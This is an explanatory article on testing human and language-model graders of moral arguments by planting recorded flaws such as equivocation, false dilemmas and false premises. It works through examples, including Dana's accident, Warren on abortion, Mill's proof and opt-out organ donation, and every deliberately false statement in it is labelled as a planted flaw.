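# Testing graders of moral arguments with deliberately planted flaws

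## What is a planted-flaw test, and why use one on graders of moral arguments?

A planted-flaw test checks whether someone who grades arguments notices a deliberate mistake. The tester writes an argument containing the mistake and records where it is and what kind it is before giving the argument to the grader. Medical journals have run such trials on their peer reviewers. The method also suits moral arguments, which language models now grade alongside people, but there is still no direct test on moral arguments.

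Here is a short moral argument with one planted mistake.

> Dana was driving home, sober and under the speed limit, when a boy ran out from between two parked cars. She braked at once but could not stop in time, and the car broke his leg. Her friends say she owes the family nothing. But Dana is responsible for the injury, because if she had taken another road, he would not have been hurt. People who are responsible for injuring a child have done wrong, and people who have done wrong owe their victims amends. So Dana should pay for the boy's treatment.

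The passage contains a verdict, that Dana should pay, and a justification, the reasons for that verdict. A planted-flaw test targets the justification. The grader scores the passage, usually with comments, without being told what the tester did to it. The tester then compares the score and comments with the record of the planted flaw. A comment that points to the broken step is good evidence that the grader caught the flaw. A low score without such a comment is weaker evidence, since the grader may have marked the passage down for something else. If the grader gives high marks and praises the logic as clear, it missed the flaw.

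The flaw is in the word "responsible". In the sentence about the other road, it means only that Dana's driving was one cause of the injury. In the next sentence it means that she was at fault. This is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses so that an argument seems to connect when it does not. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Dana is responsible for the boy's injury.
2. Anyone responsible for injuring a child has done wrong.
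3. Anyone who has done wrong owes the victim amends.
4. So Dana owes the boy amends.

If "responsible" means "a cause of" throughout, line 2 looks false, because a careful driver can cause an injury without doing wrong. If it means "at fault for" throughout, line 1 fails, because Dana was sober, drove slowly and braked quickly. Both lines look true only if the word changes meaning between them, and then line 4 does not follow.

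The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines terms that distinguish these failures. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are actually true. Dana's argument is valid but unsound if its ambiguous term keeps one meaning throughout, and invalid if the meaning shifts. A fallacy is a common kind of bad inference that people easily mistake for a good one, and equivocation is a standard example. A planted flaw need not be a fallacy, since a tester could leave the logic alone and insert a false statistic about road accidents.

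The grader may be a person, such as a tutor who marks ethics essays, or a language model instructed to score arguments. Either may work from a rubric, a list of criteria that earn or lose marks. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues for moral reasoning in language models, uses rubrics with a total of 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria and gave each a weight between −3 and +3, and a model grader decides, yes or no, whether a response meets each one. Such a rubric should reward good reasoning whichever verdict it supports. The MoReBench rubrics did so in one check, where two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on the same 30 dilemmas and the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average.

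### Why agreement is a weak check

Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so researchers usually check a grader of moral arguments by asking whether it agrees with other graders, preferably people. For *MoReBench*, two human experts marked the same responses against the same criteria and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by luck) of 0.75. In its weakest category, the best model grader reached an F1 score of 77.5 out of 100 against the experts' marks. The F1 score falls when a grader misses criteria or wrongly awards them.

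So the model grader applies the criteria much as the experts do, but this doesn't show that the criteria are right. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human rubrics did not meet the benchmark's own requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to meet it, the scores of the models under test rose by 18.4 points on average. Training a model on the verdicts of a grader that agrees with people also doesn't necessarily improve the model. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that rated arguments much as people do, and the model's accuracy on moral fables fell slightly.

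The difficulty is greater when one model checks another. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) examine moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. They argue that before trusting a model to judge this ability in another model, we would need to know that the judge has it, but whether models have it is the question at issue. They compare the practice to "having the students mark each other's homework".

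Two students who have made the same mistake will mark each other's homework correct unless the teacher gives them the answers. Something very similar happens with language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers to questions with known correct answers. Judges marked a wrong answer correct when they had made the same mistake themselves. As a result, they overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

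Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then measured how far the judges' errors went together and worked out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

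Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If φ is zero, nine judges count as nine independent votes. Kohli found φ = 0.391, which reduces them to 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges all gave the same answer 319 times, and that answer was right in 90.9% of those cases and wrong in the other 29.

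The test items were pairs of sentences, which are very different from moral essays, and a judge counted as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The figure of two votes is therefore weak evidence about moral arguments. Shared error seems to be more general, though. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave model judges rubrics for essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven sets of material with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This may partly reflect a shared habit in using the scale, such as marking low, rather than a tendency to miss the same errors.

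People can also make the same mistake as each other. Two tutors who both overlook the word "responsible" will give Dana's argument the same high mark, and their agreement will look like reliability. Human ratings are also getting harder to trust because some responses to online surveys don't come from people. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses may be inauthentic or fraudulent, a range wide enough to suggest that the true share is unknown.

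### A local answer key

A planted flaw supplies the missing answers, but only for one step of one argument. The tester knows that "responsible" changes meaning because the tester introduced the change. This knowledge does not come from another grader, so the homework objection does not apply.

The test also doesn't require anyone to know whether Dana should pay. Perhaps she should, because she can afford the bill and the family cannot, or because motorists as a group ought to cover the harm that driving does. People who think she should pay and people who think she owes nothing can still agree that the argument above fails to show that she should. The answer key is local, meaning that it covers only the broken step and leaves the moral question open.

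In ordinary logic, whether a conclusion is true is a separate question from whether the argument for it is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that all popes reside at the Vatican, that John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and that John Paul II is therefore a pope. Everything in it was true when he was pope, but the argument is invalid because a Swiss Guard can live there too. A grader therefore has no reason to reject a conclusion just because the argument for it is bad, or to pass an argument just because its conclusion is attractive. One exception, explained in an open logic textbook from CAUL, the council of Australasian university librarians, is that a deductive argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. This seldom helps in ethics, because people are usually arguing about whether the conclusion is true.

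Kilov and colleagues took 1,000 short moral cases and added material that should make no moral difference, such as an unrelated emotional story or somebody else's chat history. They then measured whether eight models still listed the same morally relevant features, and the models mostly did. But the researchers write that a test of this kind "cannot establish correctness", and a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. Planting a flaw makes a change that ought to matter. A grader that gives every fluent essay a B-plus would look consistent when the additions are irrelevant, but it would fail the test once an essay contained a serious mistake.

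The key does depend on people accepting that the step is broken, and some readers may not accept this in Dana's case. They may hold that causing harm to a child is a wrong even when the person who caused it is not at fault. For them, line 2 is true in the causal sense, so the word can keep the same meaning throughout and the argument succeeds. These readers have no reason to call what the tester planted a flaw.

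### The worry about polish

Language models write smoothly, and a grader might reward the smoothness. Much of this worry goes back to *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. The study asked US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages on why some act was or was not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 wrote one passage and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68. After attention checks, the analysis included 286 of the 299 people who completed the survey. While rating the passages, participants were not told that a machine had written any of them.

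They rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, rationality, trustworthiness and virtue. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably. The preference was consistent but small. The median overall score was −1.4 on a scale from −10 (choosing GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (choosing the student in every pair).

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in *Scientific Reports*, the journal that had published the study, attributed the result to style. The study's design allowed for that explanation, since GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. When participants later learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 70% named word choice as a difference between the two, and 70% named length. Aharoni and colleagues had anticipated this problem and capped GPT-4's answers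 at 600 characters, but they did not match the lengths exactly because they wanted the answers to stay typical of the model. They also doubted that style and content can be fully separated, since readers judge a thought partly by its wording. One pair of passages was about a man who holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student wrote that the man's intentions were wrong from the beginning, and GPT-4 wrote of "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4 may have given a better reason, or much the same reason in better wording.

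More recent evidence counts against the simplest version of the style explanation. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants justifications written by people and by models from the older GPT-3.5 family. Length, typos and first-person pronouns affected whether participants thought a machine had written a justification, but were not independently associated with whether they agreed with it. Participants agreed less with justifications they thought a machine had written. However, agreeing with a justification is not quite the same as grading it, because a reader can agree with one that is badly argued.

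None of these experiments used passages with a flaw recorded in advance. When people prefer the longer and smoother passage, we can't tell from their ratings whether they are rewarding the prose or the reasons. A tester can check this by planting a flaw, which means breaking one step of the argument while keeping the prose as smooth as before. A grader who follows the reasoning should then mark the passage down, and one who goes by the prose will not.

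## Which errors count as flaws when people disagree about morality?

A planted flaw is useful only if the grader has no good reason to let it pass. In medicine, the tester can usually check this by looking up the answer. In ethics, informed people disagree about moral principles, so a tester can easily plant something that looks like a mistake only from the tester's own position. For example, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, might plant the premise that a lie is wrong even when it does more good than harm. A grader who follows Kant would accept this premise. The tester would record a miss, but it wouldn't show how well the grader follows an argument.

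So a planted error has to be an error on every serious ethical view, meaning every view that informed people hold and can defend.

Dana's argument from the previous section doesn't quite meet this requirement, because someone who thinks it is wrong to injure a child even without being at fault can accept every line. A small fix is to have the passage claim that drivers who are responsible for injuring a child have been careless, and that careless drivers owe their victims amends. No ethical view implies that a driver was careless just because her choice of road was one cause of an accident, and nothing else in the story suggests that Dana was careless.

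Charitable reading is a second reason a grader might pass over a flaw without failing. Sensible readers read an argument in its best light and fill in what the author evidently took for granted. If one obvious premise would repair the broken step, a grader who doesn't comment may have supplied it without thinking.

### What a good argument needs

The philosopher Trudy Govier proposed three conditions for a good everyday argument. Its premises must be reasonable to believe (acceptability), bear on the conclusion (relevance), and together give enough reason to accept the conclusion (grounds). An argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds, because a premise with no bearing on the conclusion can't help to establish it. But an argument with relevant premises can still fail on grounds. "One nurse stole morphine, so hospitals shouldn't trust nurses with drugs" may have a true and relevant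 premise, but one nurse's theft is far too little evidence for a conclusion about nurses in general.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used these conditions to grade how well nine language models defended their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. They wanted a utilitarian justification and a deontological one (based on duties) to be able to score equally well. That is possible only up to a point, because a grader can apply part of each condition without taking a moral side and part of it only by taking one:

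- **Acceptability.** Anyone can check a claim about how many kidney donors die. But a Kantian will accept the premise that we may never use a person merely as a means, and a utilitarian will not.
- **Relevance.** A surgeon's star sign has no bearing on whether she may operate without consent. Whether she intended a patient's death or only foresaw it matters a great deal on some views and not at all on others.
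- **Grounds.** Everybody can see that one thieving nurse proves little about nurses. How many lives a lie must save before it is justified depends on the theory.

The results show how much of the grading can depend on contested flaws. The models' defences almost never failed on relevance and seldom on acceptability. Most failures were on grounds, or on whether the defence as a whole had answered the questions. Typically a model had narrowed its claim under questioning and was marked down for it. Henselmans and colleagues concede that whether the narrowing was justified is "a normative question", which their scoring doesn't settle. Their two model judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, but they failed only 18.2% of defences, so they would have agreed roughly 70% of the time by chance. The scoring is easier to justify for the defences that the researchers call indefensible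 in the strict sense, which contradict themselves or rest on false premises.

The study also used the work of Douglas Walton, who catalogued more than sixty common patterns of everyday reasoning, called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments that use it. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, give the example of argument from expert opinion. Its critical questions include whether the person cited is a genuine expert and whether the matter falls within that person's field. An argument about the climate passes if it cites a named climatologist but fails if it cites a talk-show host instead. On this account, a fallacy is an argument that fails one of its scheme's critical questions in a characteristic way. Because using the scheme is not itself a flaw, a fair test also needs scheme-matched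 controls, which are good arguments that use the same scheme.

When an argument fails a critical question, the failure is a neutral flaw if the question is about facts. In an argument from consequences, whether a new law will raise rents is a factual question, but whether higher rents would be unjust is a moral one. Similarly, in an argument from expert opinion, we can establish who is an expert on the climate, but people disagree about who, if anyone, is an expert on the wrongness of abortion.

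In the study of nine models, about 67% of justifications used what Walton calls value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that some value supports. About another 16% argued from consequences. Many of the questions a critic would naturally ask about such moral arguments are about values, though a tester can still find factual questions to exploit.

### The candidates, one by one

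A passage can be labelled with a textbook fallacy and contain no error. In *MAFALDA*, a collection of 200 texts for testing fallacy detection, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) describe a passage on how Russia would gain shipping routes and energy reserves as the Arctic ice melts. An earlier dataset had labelled it an appeal to emotion, but they saw no fallacy, since Russia does stand to gain. They also report that when earlier researchers had annotators decide whether Reddit comments contained a fallacy, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.68. Much of that range indicates moderate agreement at best. Moral essays probably give annotators at least as much to disagree about, so a tester has to look at what each type of error involves.

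**Formally invalid inference.** Here is an example: "If a patient has not consented to an operation, the operation is wrong. This patient has consented. So the operation is not wrong." The conclusion doesn't follow, whatever one thinks about consent, because the operation could be wrong for some other reason. The flaw is therefore neutral. A charitable reader might still make the argument valid by taking the author to mean that operations are wrong *only* if the patient hasn't consented. The tester can prevent this by having the author say earlier that useless operations are wrong even with consent.

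An argument can be invalid without being flawed, though. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, that definition covers the argument from the climatologist, since climatologists are sometimes wrong. It also covers most good moral arguments, which generally support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. An invalid step is a fair flaw to plant when the author presents it as a proof.

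**False empirical premise.** An example is "Half of all living kidney donors die within a month of the operation, so hospitals should stop accepting them." The figure is far too high, and the correct one doesn't depend on any ethical theory. A charitable reading doesn't help much either, unless the argument would still work with the true figure, in which case it didn't depend on the false one. The tester has to choose a settled fact. Whether the death penalty deters murder would be a bad choice, because people's answers tend to follow their moral views.

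A grader may also miss a false statistic because they don't know the true one. Under the *MAFALDA* definition, "All Americans love Trump, and therefore Biden loves Trump" is not a fallacy, because the conclusion would follow if the premise were true. A grader told to look only for fallacies could therefore be right to ignore the kidney figure.

A circular argument assumes its own conclusion, as in "Capital punishment is wrong, because the state is never justified in putting a criminal to death." This argument is valid, and its premise may even be true, but supporters and opponents of capital punishment can both see that it gives a doubter no reason to change sides. A charitable reader could take the sentence as a statement of principle instead of an argument. That reading is harder to defend when the argument takes several steps to return to its starting point and the author then claims to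 have proved the case.

The boundary is not sharp, because every valid argument in some sense already contains its conclusion. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, notes that John Stuart Mill thought valid deductions are not genuine proofs for this reason. Few graders would probably agree with Mill, but a tester who wants graders to agree on the flaw should make the restatement of the conclusion obvious.

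A **false dilemma** presents two options as if there were no others. *MAFALDA* gives the example that people must either support a certain presidential candidate or be against America. Some false dilemmas are neutral. Everyone can see that "Either we give the last ventilator to the youngest patient or we leave it unused" overlooks the other patients. The flaw is open to dispute in "Either animals have the same rights as people or we may treat them as we like." Most people believe in something between the two, but a philosopher could argue that no position in between is stable, and that would be a substantive claim in ethics. Charitable readers also tend to assume that an author left out an option because it was obviously unacceptable. According to Singh and colleagues, false dilemma is also one of the types that fit Walton's catalogue less cleanly, so a standard critical question is less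 help to the tester.

**Weak analogy.** Some writers compare factory farming to slavery. Readers who think slavery was wrong mainly because of the suffering it caused may find the comparison strong, while those who think the main wrong was denying people their freedom as persons may find it weak. They disagree about which similarities matter morally, and a grader has to decide that question to grade the analogy. A tester could make an analogy fail on the facts, for example by claiming that caged hens can roam as freely as hens in a field, but the planted flaw would then really be a false empirical premise.

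A disputed moral premise can't serve as a planted flaw, because a grader can't mark down "lying is always wrong" as an error without taking a side. A premise that no serious view supports, such as that the pain of red-haired people doesn't count, would avoid this problem. But it would test whether the grader shares ordinary moral beliefs, and a grader could pass that test without following the argument.

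### Warren and the two senses of "human"

Equivocation looks like the safest flaw of all, since it seems to be a matter of language and not of morals. A famous case shows that it isn't always. Warren (1996), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, an essay that first appeared in 1973, criticises this argument:

1. Killing an innocent human being is wrong.
2. Every fetus is an innocent human being.
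3. So killing a fetus is wrong.

Mary Anne Warren, who defended abortion, distinguishes two senses of "human". In the genetic sense, a human is any member of our species. In the moral sense, a human is a full member of the moral community, with full and equal moral rights. She thinks line 1 is self-evident only if "human" is meant in the moral sense, and line 2 avoids assuming the argument's conclusion only if "human" is meant in the genetic sense. On her account, the argument persuades people because they don't notice the "slide of meaning" between the two lines.

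Warren argues that if "human" keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, one of the premises begs the question. If the meaning is genetic, line 1 assumes that every member of the species has a right to life. If it is moral, line 2 assumes that fetuses have full moral rights.

But an opponent of abortion can use the genetic sense throughout, which makes the argument valid, and say that line 1 is true. Warren can still object that the opponent has assumed too much, but that is a different objection, and its success depends on whether there are independent reasons for believing line 1. *Mary Anne Warren*, a summary of her essay on a University of Maryland philosophy site, more mildly calls the premise "questionable" where Warren calls it question-begging. Testers should avoid planting questionable moral premises.

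Warren then argued that moral rights belong to persons, and she listed five traits central to being a person: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. She held that anything with none of the five is certainly not a person. She admitted that if her opponents rejected the list, which she didn't expect, she would not know how else to convince them, and the dispute "could not be settled objectively". But the disagreement has lasted. In *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, Furlan (2022) denies that being a person is as obviously central to having full moral rights as Warren assumed.

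A grader who doesn't mention the word "human" in this argument may have missed the ambiguity. Or the grader may have taken "human" to mean "member of the species" both times and judged the argument valid, as it is on that reading, and the tester can't tell from the score which happened.

Whoever plants the flaw can check for this problem in advance by holding the word fixed in each sense in turn and seeing why the argument fails. Warren's case doesn't pass this check, because both failures depend on a moral judgment about who has rights. Dana's original argument doesn't pass either, because with the sense "a cause of" it fails only for people who think that a blameless driver has done no wrong. The version about carelessness is fit to plant because it fails on the facts in both senses.

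### Mill and the two senses of "desirable"

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He writes that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he argues, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He concludes that happiness is a good because each person desires his own happiness.

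Moore (1903) made this passage notorious by attacking it in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*. He argued that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. People have bad desires as well as good ones, so the fact that they desire a thing doesn't show that they ought to. Moore called this a "naïve and artless" case of the naturalistic fallacy, his name for defining "good" as some natural property, such as being desired. Half a century later, Atkinson (1957) wrote in *J. S. Mill's "Proof" Of The Principle Of Utility* that critics still very commonly accused Mill of two obvious fallacies in the proof, of which this was the first.

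Mill's defenders point to his wording. He opens the chapter by saying that questions about ultimate ends do not admit of proof in the ordinary sense, and he speaks of "proof" that a thing is visible but only of "evidence" that a thing is desirable. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Mill never treated "desired" and "desirable" as the same. When a tomato looks red to me, I have evidence that it is red, although the lighting may be misleading. Similarly, to desire something is for it to seem good to me, and this is evidence that it is good, which other evidence can outweigh. Bad desires therefore do not refute Mill's argument, just as optical illusions do not refute the view that sight gives us evidence.

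Sayre-McCord's defence is limited, because he doesn't accept the psychology on which the rest of the proof depends, in particular the claim that people desire things only in proportion to how pleasant the idea of them is. He also rejects an older defence, that nothing can be worth desiring unless people can desire it, because this shows only that happiness could be good and gives no positive reason to think that it is. In *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, Millgram (2000) finds the argument "tight" but "deeply incoherent", and he blames Mill's instrumentalism, roughly the view that practical reasoning is only about how to achieve the ends we already have.

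Suppose a tester gave graders this passage and used Moore's objection as the answer key. A grader who agreed with Sayre-McCord would accept the step, and one who agreed with Millgram would criticise a different part of the argument. Both would be marked as having missed the flaw. A grader who gave Moore's objection would pass, but might only be remembering it. This is a concern with language models because their training text very likely includes many discussions of the passage.

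It is possible to keep the ambiguity and remove the dispute:

> A thing is desirable if people can desire it, just as it is visible if people can see it. Clearly, people can desire revenge, so revenge is desirable. We ought to pursue whatever is desirable, so we ought to pursue revenge.

Here the author has defined "desirable", so nobody can read the passage as being about evidence. If the word keeps its defined meaning, the last sentence requires us to pursue everything people are able to desire, which is impossible because people desire incompatible things. If the word means "worth desiring" there, its meaning has changed. Neither Moore nor Sayre-McCord would have a reason to accept this argument.

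### From "is" to "ought"

Moore's complaint is close to one David Hume made in the eighteenth century, that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and then, without explanation, start making claims about what ought to be. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, takes this to be an instance of a general truth about logic, that "you cannot get out what you haven't put in". Premises with no claims about what ought to be done can't by themselves entail that anything ought to be done, just as premises with no mention of hedgehogs can't entail anything of substance about hedgehogs.

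There are two well-known replies. In 1960, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued roughly as follows: people in England often drink tea, so either people in England often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This argument is valid, so if its conclusion counts as moral, a moral conclusion follows from a non-moral premise. If it doesn't, we can use it as a non-moral premise, add that people in England do *not* often drink tea, and validly reach the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Pigden answers that the "ought" in the first argument doesn't affect its validity, since the argument would still be valid if "are hedgehogs" replaced "ought to be shot". Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment* under the same title, reports that Russell has proved a version of Hume's principle that survives Prior's examples.

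Searle (1964) gives the other reply in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Searle argues that, in normal circumstances, Jones has then made a promise. By promising, he has placed himself under an obligation, so he is under an obligation and, other things being equal, he ought to pay. Critics objected that Searle had relied on an unstated moral premise, that people ought to keep their promises. He replied that this premise is true by definition, because to promise is to undertake an obligation.

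Even if Hume was right that an "ought" can't follow from an "is" alone, leaving out the "ought" premise makes a poor planted flaw. For example, someone might argue, "The library has no ramp, so people in wheelchairs can't get in. The council should build one." The conclusion doesn't strictly follow without another premise, perhaps that public buildings should be open to people in wheelchairs. But almost every reader supplies that premise without noticing, and it would be pedantic for a grader to take off marks for its absence.

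Even researchers defining fallacies seem to fill in missing moral premises. Helwe and colleagues write that the premise entails the conclusion in an argument that you should wear a mask on public transport during a pandemic because otherwise you could get infected. It does so only if we add that you should avoid getting infected. They later call it a fallacy to argue that you should wear a tin foil hat because it protects you against mind control, on the grounds that it doesn't. The two arguments have the same form, and by the paper's own definition a false premise is not enough to make a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues seem to have supplied the missing "ought" both times and then judged whether the stated premise was true.

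A charitable reader can't rescue an argument by supplying a missing premise that nobody would accept. "People kept slaves for thousands of years, so slavery was right" needs the premise that whatever people have done for long enough is right. But the fault is then in the moral premise, and graders will disagree about milder cases. Some will find "People have always eaten meat, so it is all right to eat meat" hopeless, while others will find it reasonable because they think long-standing custom deserves some weight.

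### How the types compare

| Flaw type | Theory-neutral? | Repairable by charity? | Checkable without outside facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally invalid inference | Yes, if the author presents it as a proof | Sometimes, unless the passage rules out the extra premise | Yes |
| Equivocation | Yes, if the argument fails in each fixed sense for non-moral reasons | Sometimes, if one sense works throughout | Usually |
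| False empirical premise | Yes, if the fact is settled | Rarely | No, unless the passage contradicts it |
| Circularity | Yes, if the restatement is plain | Sometimes, as a statement of principle | Yes |
| False dilemma | Only if the missing option is a plain matter of fact | Often | Sometimes |
| Weak analogy | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |
| Missing step from "is" to "ought" | Mostly, though Searle disputes some cases | Nearly always | Yes |
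| Disputed moral premise | No | Needs no repair on views that accept it | Facts alone won't settle it |

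## How is a flawed argument built so that it reads as well as a good one?

Once a tester has chosen a type of error, the next job is to put it into an argument without spoiling the prose. The tester can do this by making two versions of one argument that differ at a single step:

1. Start from an argument that is already good, and write out its premises as a numbered list.
2. Find a load-bearing step, a premise or inference without which the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To test a step, delete it and see whether the rest still gives a reason for the conclusion.
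3. Plan the flaw before touching the prose. Write down which step will break, what kind of error will break it, and what a grader would have to say to count as having caught it.
4. Edit the prose to carry out the plan, and change nothing else.
5. Rewrite the clean and flawed versions with the same tool, such as one language model under one set of instructions.
6. Match the two versions for length, tone and confidence.
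7. Check that nothing except the flaw shows which version is which.
8. Ask experts who don't know the plan to examine both versions, and keep the pair only if they confirm that the flaw is real and the clean version sound.

A tester could also write the flawed argument from scratch, but editing keeps the two versions closer together.

### A clean argument for opt-out organ donation

Under an opt-in system, doctors may take a dead person's organs only if that person agreed while alive. Under an opt-out system, also called presumed consent, they may take the organs unless the person objected. Here is an argument that American states should switch to opt-out.

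> More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and over 5,500 died waiting in 2022. American states now rely on people to sign up as donors. They could instead require every adult to answer yes or no, but the evidence so far suggests this would not sign up more people. A third option is an opt-out law, which lets doctors use a dead person's organs unless that person had objected. Such laws have been associated with more donation after death where governments enforced them strictly and families had little power to refuse, so the states should make theirs strict. Some countries have lost living donors after switching, so a state should repeal its law if transplants fall overall. Doctors would take organs from some people who never agreed. But every adult would get a letter about the law and could refuse by returning a form, and when refusing is that easy, saving a life matters more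 than having an explicit yes. So the states should pass opt-out laws.

Most of the facts come from one study, *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026), which compared 94 countries and found that opt-out laws were associated with more donation only under strict enforcement and a limited family veto. Weak opt-out laws made little difference or were associated with less donation. *Opt In?* also cites evidence that requiring people to answer yes or no, which it calls mandated or "active" choice, registers no more people than opt-in does.

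The argument's steps are:

1. Americans are dying because there are too few organs.
2. A state can keep opt-in, require an answer from everyone, or pass an opt-out law.
3. Requiring an answer signs up no more people than opt-in.
4. Strict opt-out laws go with more donation after death.
5. A state can repeal its law if it loses so many living donors that transplants fall.
6. A strict opt-out law takes organs from some people who never agreed, but it makes refusing easy.
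7. When refusing is easy, saving a life matters more than having an explicit yes.
8. So the states should pass opt-out laws.

Line 7 is a moral premise that many people would reject. The passage still counts as a clean version, because a clean version only has to be free of the planted error. The premise is stated explicitly, and a grader who rejects it can still see that the argument would give a good reason for the conclusion if the premise were true.

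Some details don't affect the argument. If the passage put the deaths in 2022 at 55,000 instead of 5,500, it would contain a false claim, but the argument depends only on the fact that people die waiting. But without line 4, there is no reason to expect an opt-out law to save anyone. Without line 3, a state might do just as well by asking everybody, and so avoid taking organs from people who never agreed. Without line 7, the passage doesn't address the objection that doctors need a person's agreement. Each flawed version below breaks the argument at one of these lines.

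### Three flawed versions

**Equivocation.** This version replaces the two sentences just before the conclusion, and leaves everything else as it was.

> Every adult would get a letter about the law and could refuse by returning a form. Anyone who did not refuse would have consented to donation. People who have consented to donation have decided to give their organs, so doctors would only be carrying out their wishes.

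"Consented" means "did not object" in the first sentence and "actually agreed" in the second. If it means "did not object" both times, the second sentence is false, since a man who throws the letter away unopened has not objected but hasn't decided anything either. If it means "actually agreed" both times, the first sentence is false, since the same man never agreed to anything. These are factual errors, so graders can recognise them whatever they think about the ethics of organ donation.

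The passage still needs an answer to the worry that doctors would be taking organs without permission. Its only answer now is that they would be following the donors' wishes, which is untrue for the man with the unopened letter. Restoring the original sentences gives the passage a debatable answer that doesn't treat silence as agreement.

The same change of meaning is easy to make outside a test. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known 2003 study of consent rates in 11 European countries. The average was 98% in the opt-out countries, where it counted people who had not opted out, and about 15% in the opt-in countries, where it counted people who had opted in. In a third sense, consent is given by the family. Doctors in the UK still ask relatives, even though England, Wales and Scotland have opt-out laws, and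 Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after ‘sharp’ decline in organ donation* reports that the family consent rate fell from 67% in 2020/21 to 57% more recently. The flawed sentences don't mention families, because a third sense would make it harder to say which change of meaning the tester had planted.

**False dilemma.** This version replaces the two sentences that introduce the yes-or-no system and the opt-out law.

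> They must either carry on like this or pass an opt-out law, which lets doctors use a dead person's organs unless that person had objected. Carrying on would probably leave thousands more to die, so the law is the right choice.

The passage leaves out a third option, which is to require everyone to say whether they would donate. This option does exist, and it matters because it would avoid a drawback of opt-out mentioned later in the passage, that doctors would take organs from people who never agreed. The rest of the passage still gives some reason to think a strict opt-out law is better than opt-in, but no reason to prefer it to asking everyone. Restoring the original sentences brings back the third option and the reason for rejecting it.

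This is the easiest of the three flaws to excuse. A grader who knows the research may assume that the author left out the yes-or-no system because it doesn't help. The words "only two choices" make that assumption harder to hold, but not impossible. The tester could prevent it by setting both versions in an invented country, about which the grader knows only what is in the passage.

**False empirical premise.** Here a single sentence changes, the one about where opt-out laws have gone with more donation.

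> Such laws have sharply increased donation after death in every country that has switched to them, even where families could still refuse, so the states can let families keep that power.

The best evidence against this is *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025), which compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. All six at first let relatives overrule the presumption of consent, as the false sentence recommends. After switching, they had an average of 1.21 more deceased donors per million people a year, or 7% more, than the estimated trend without a switch. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.70 to 3.12, so the true average effect could be zero. Argentina and Wales each gained about five donors per million, and England lost about three. England switched in May 2020, early in the pandemic,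 which may have distorted its figure, but Slovakia and Scotland showed no clear rise either. The number of living donors fell by 29% on average, which is why the clean version has a sentence about them.

Dallacker and colleagues also found no average increase, in a partly different set of five countries. In their data, the odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year whichever law was in force. If the false premise were only that donation rose after each switch, a grader could defend it for many countries, because donation was rising anyway. The planted sentence therefore says that the laws increased donation.

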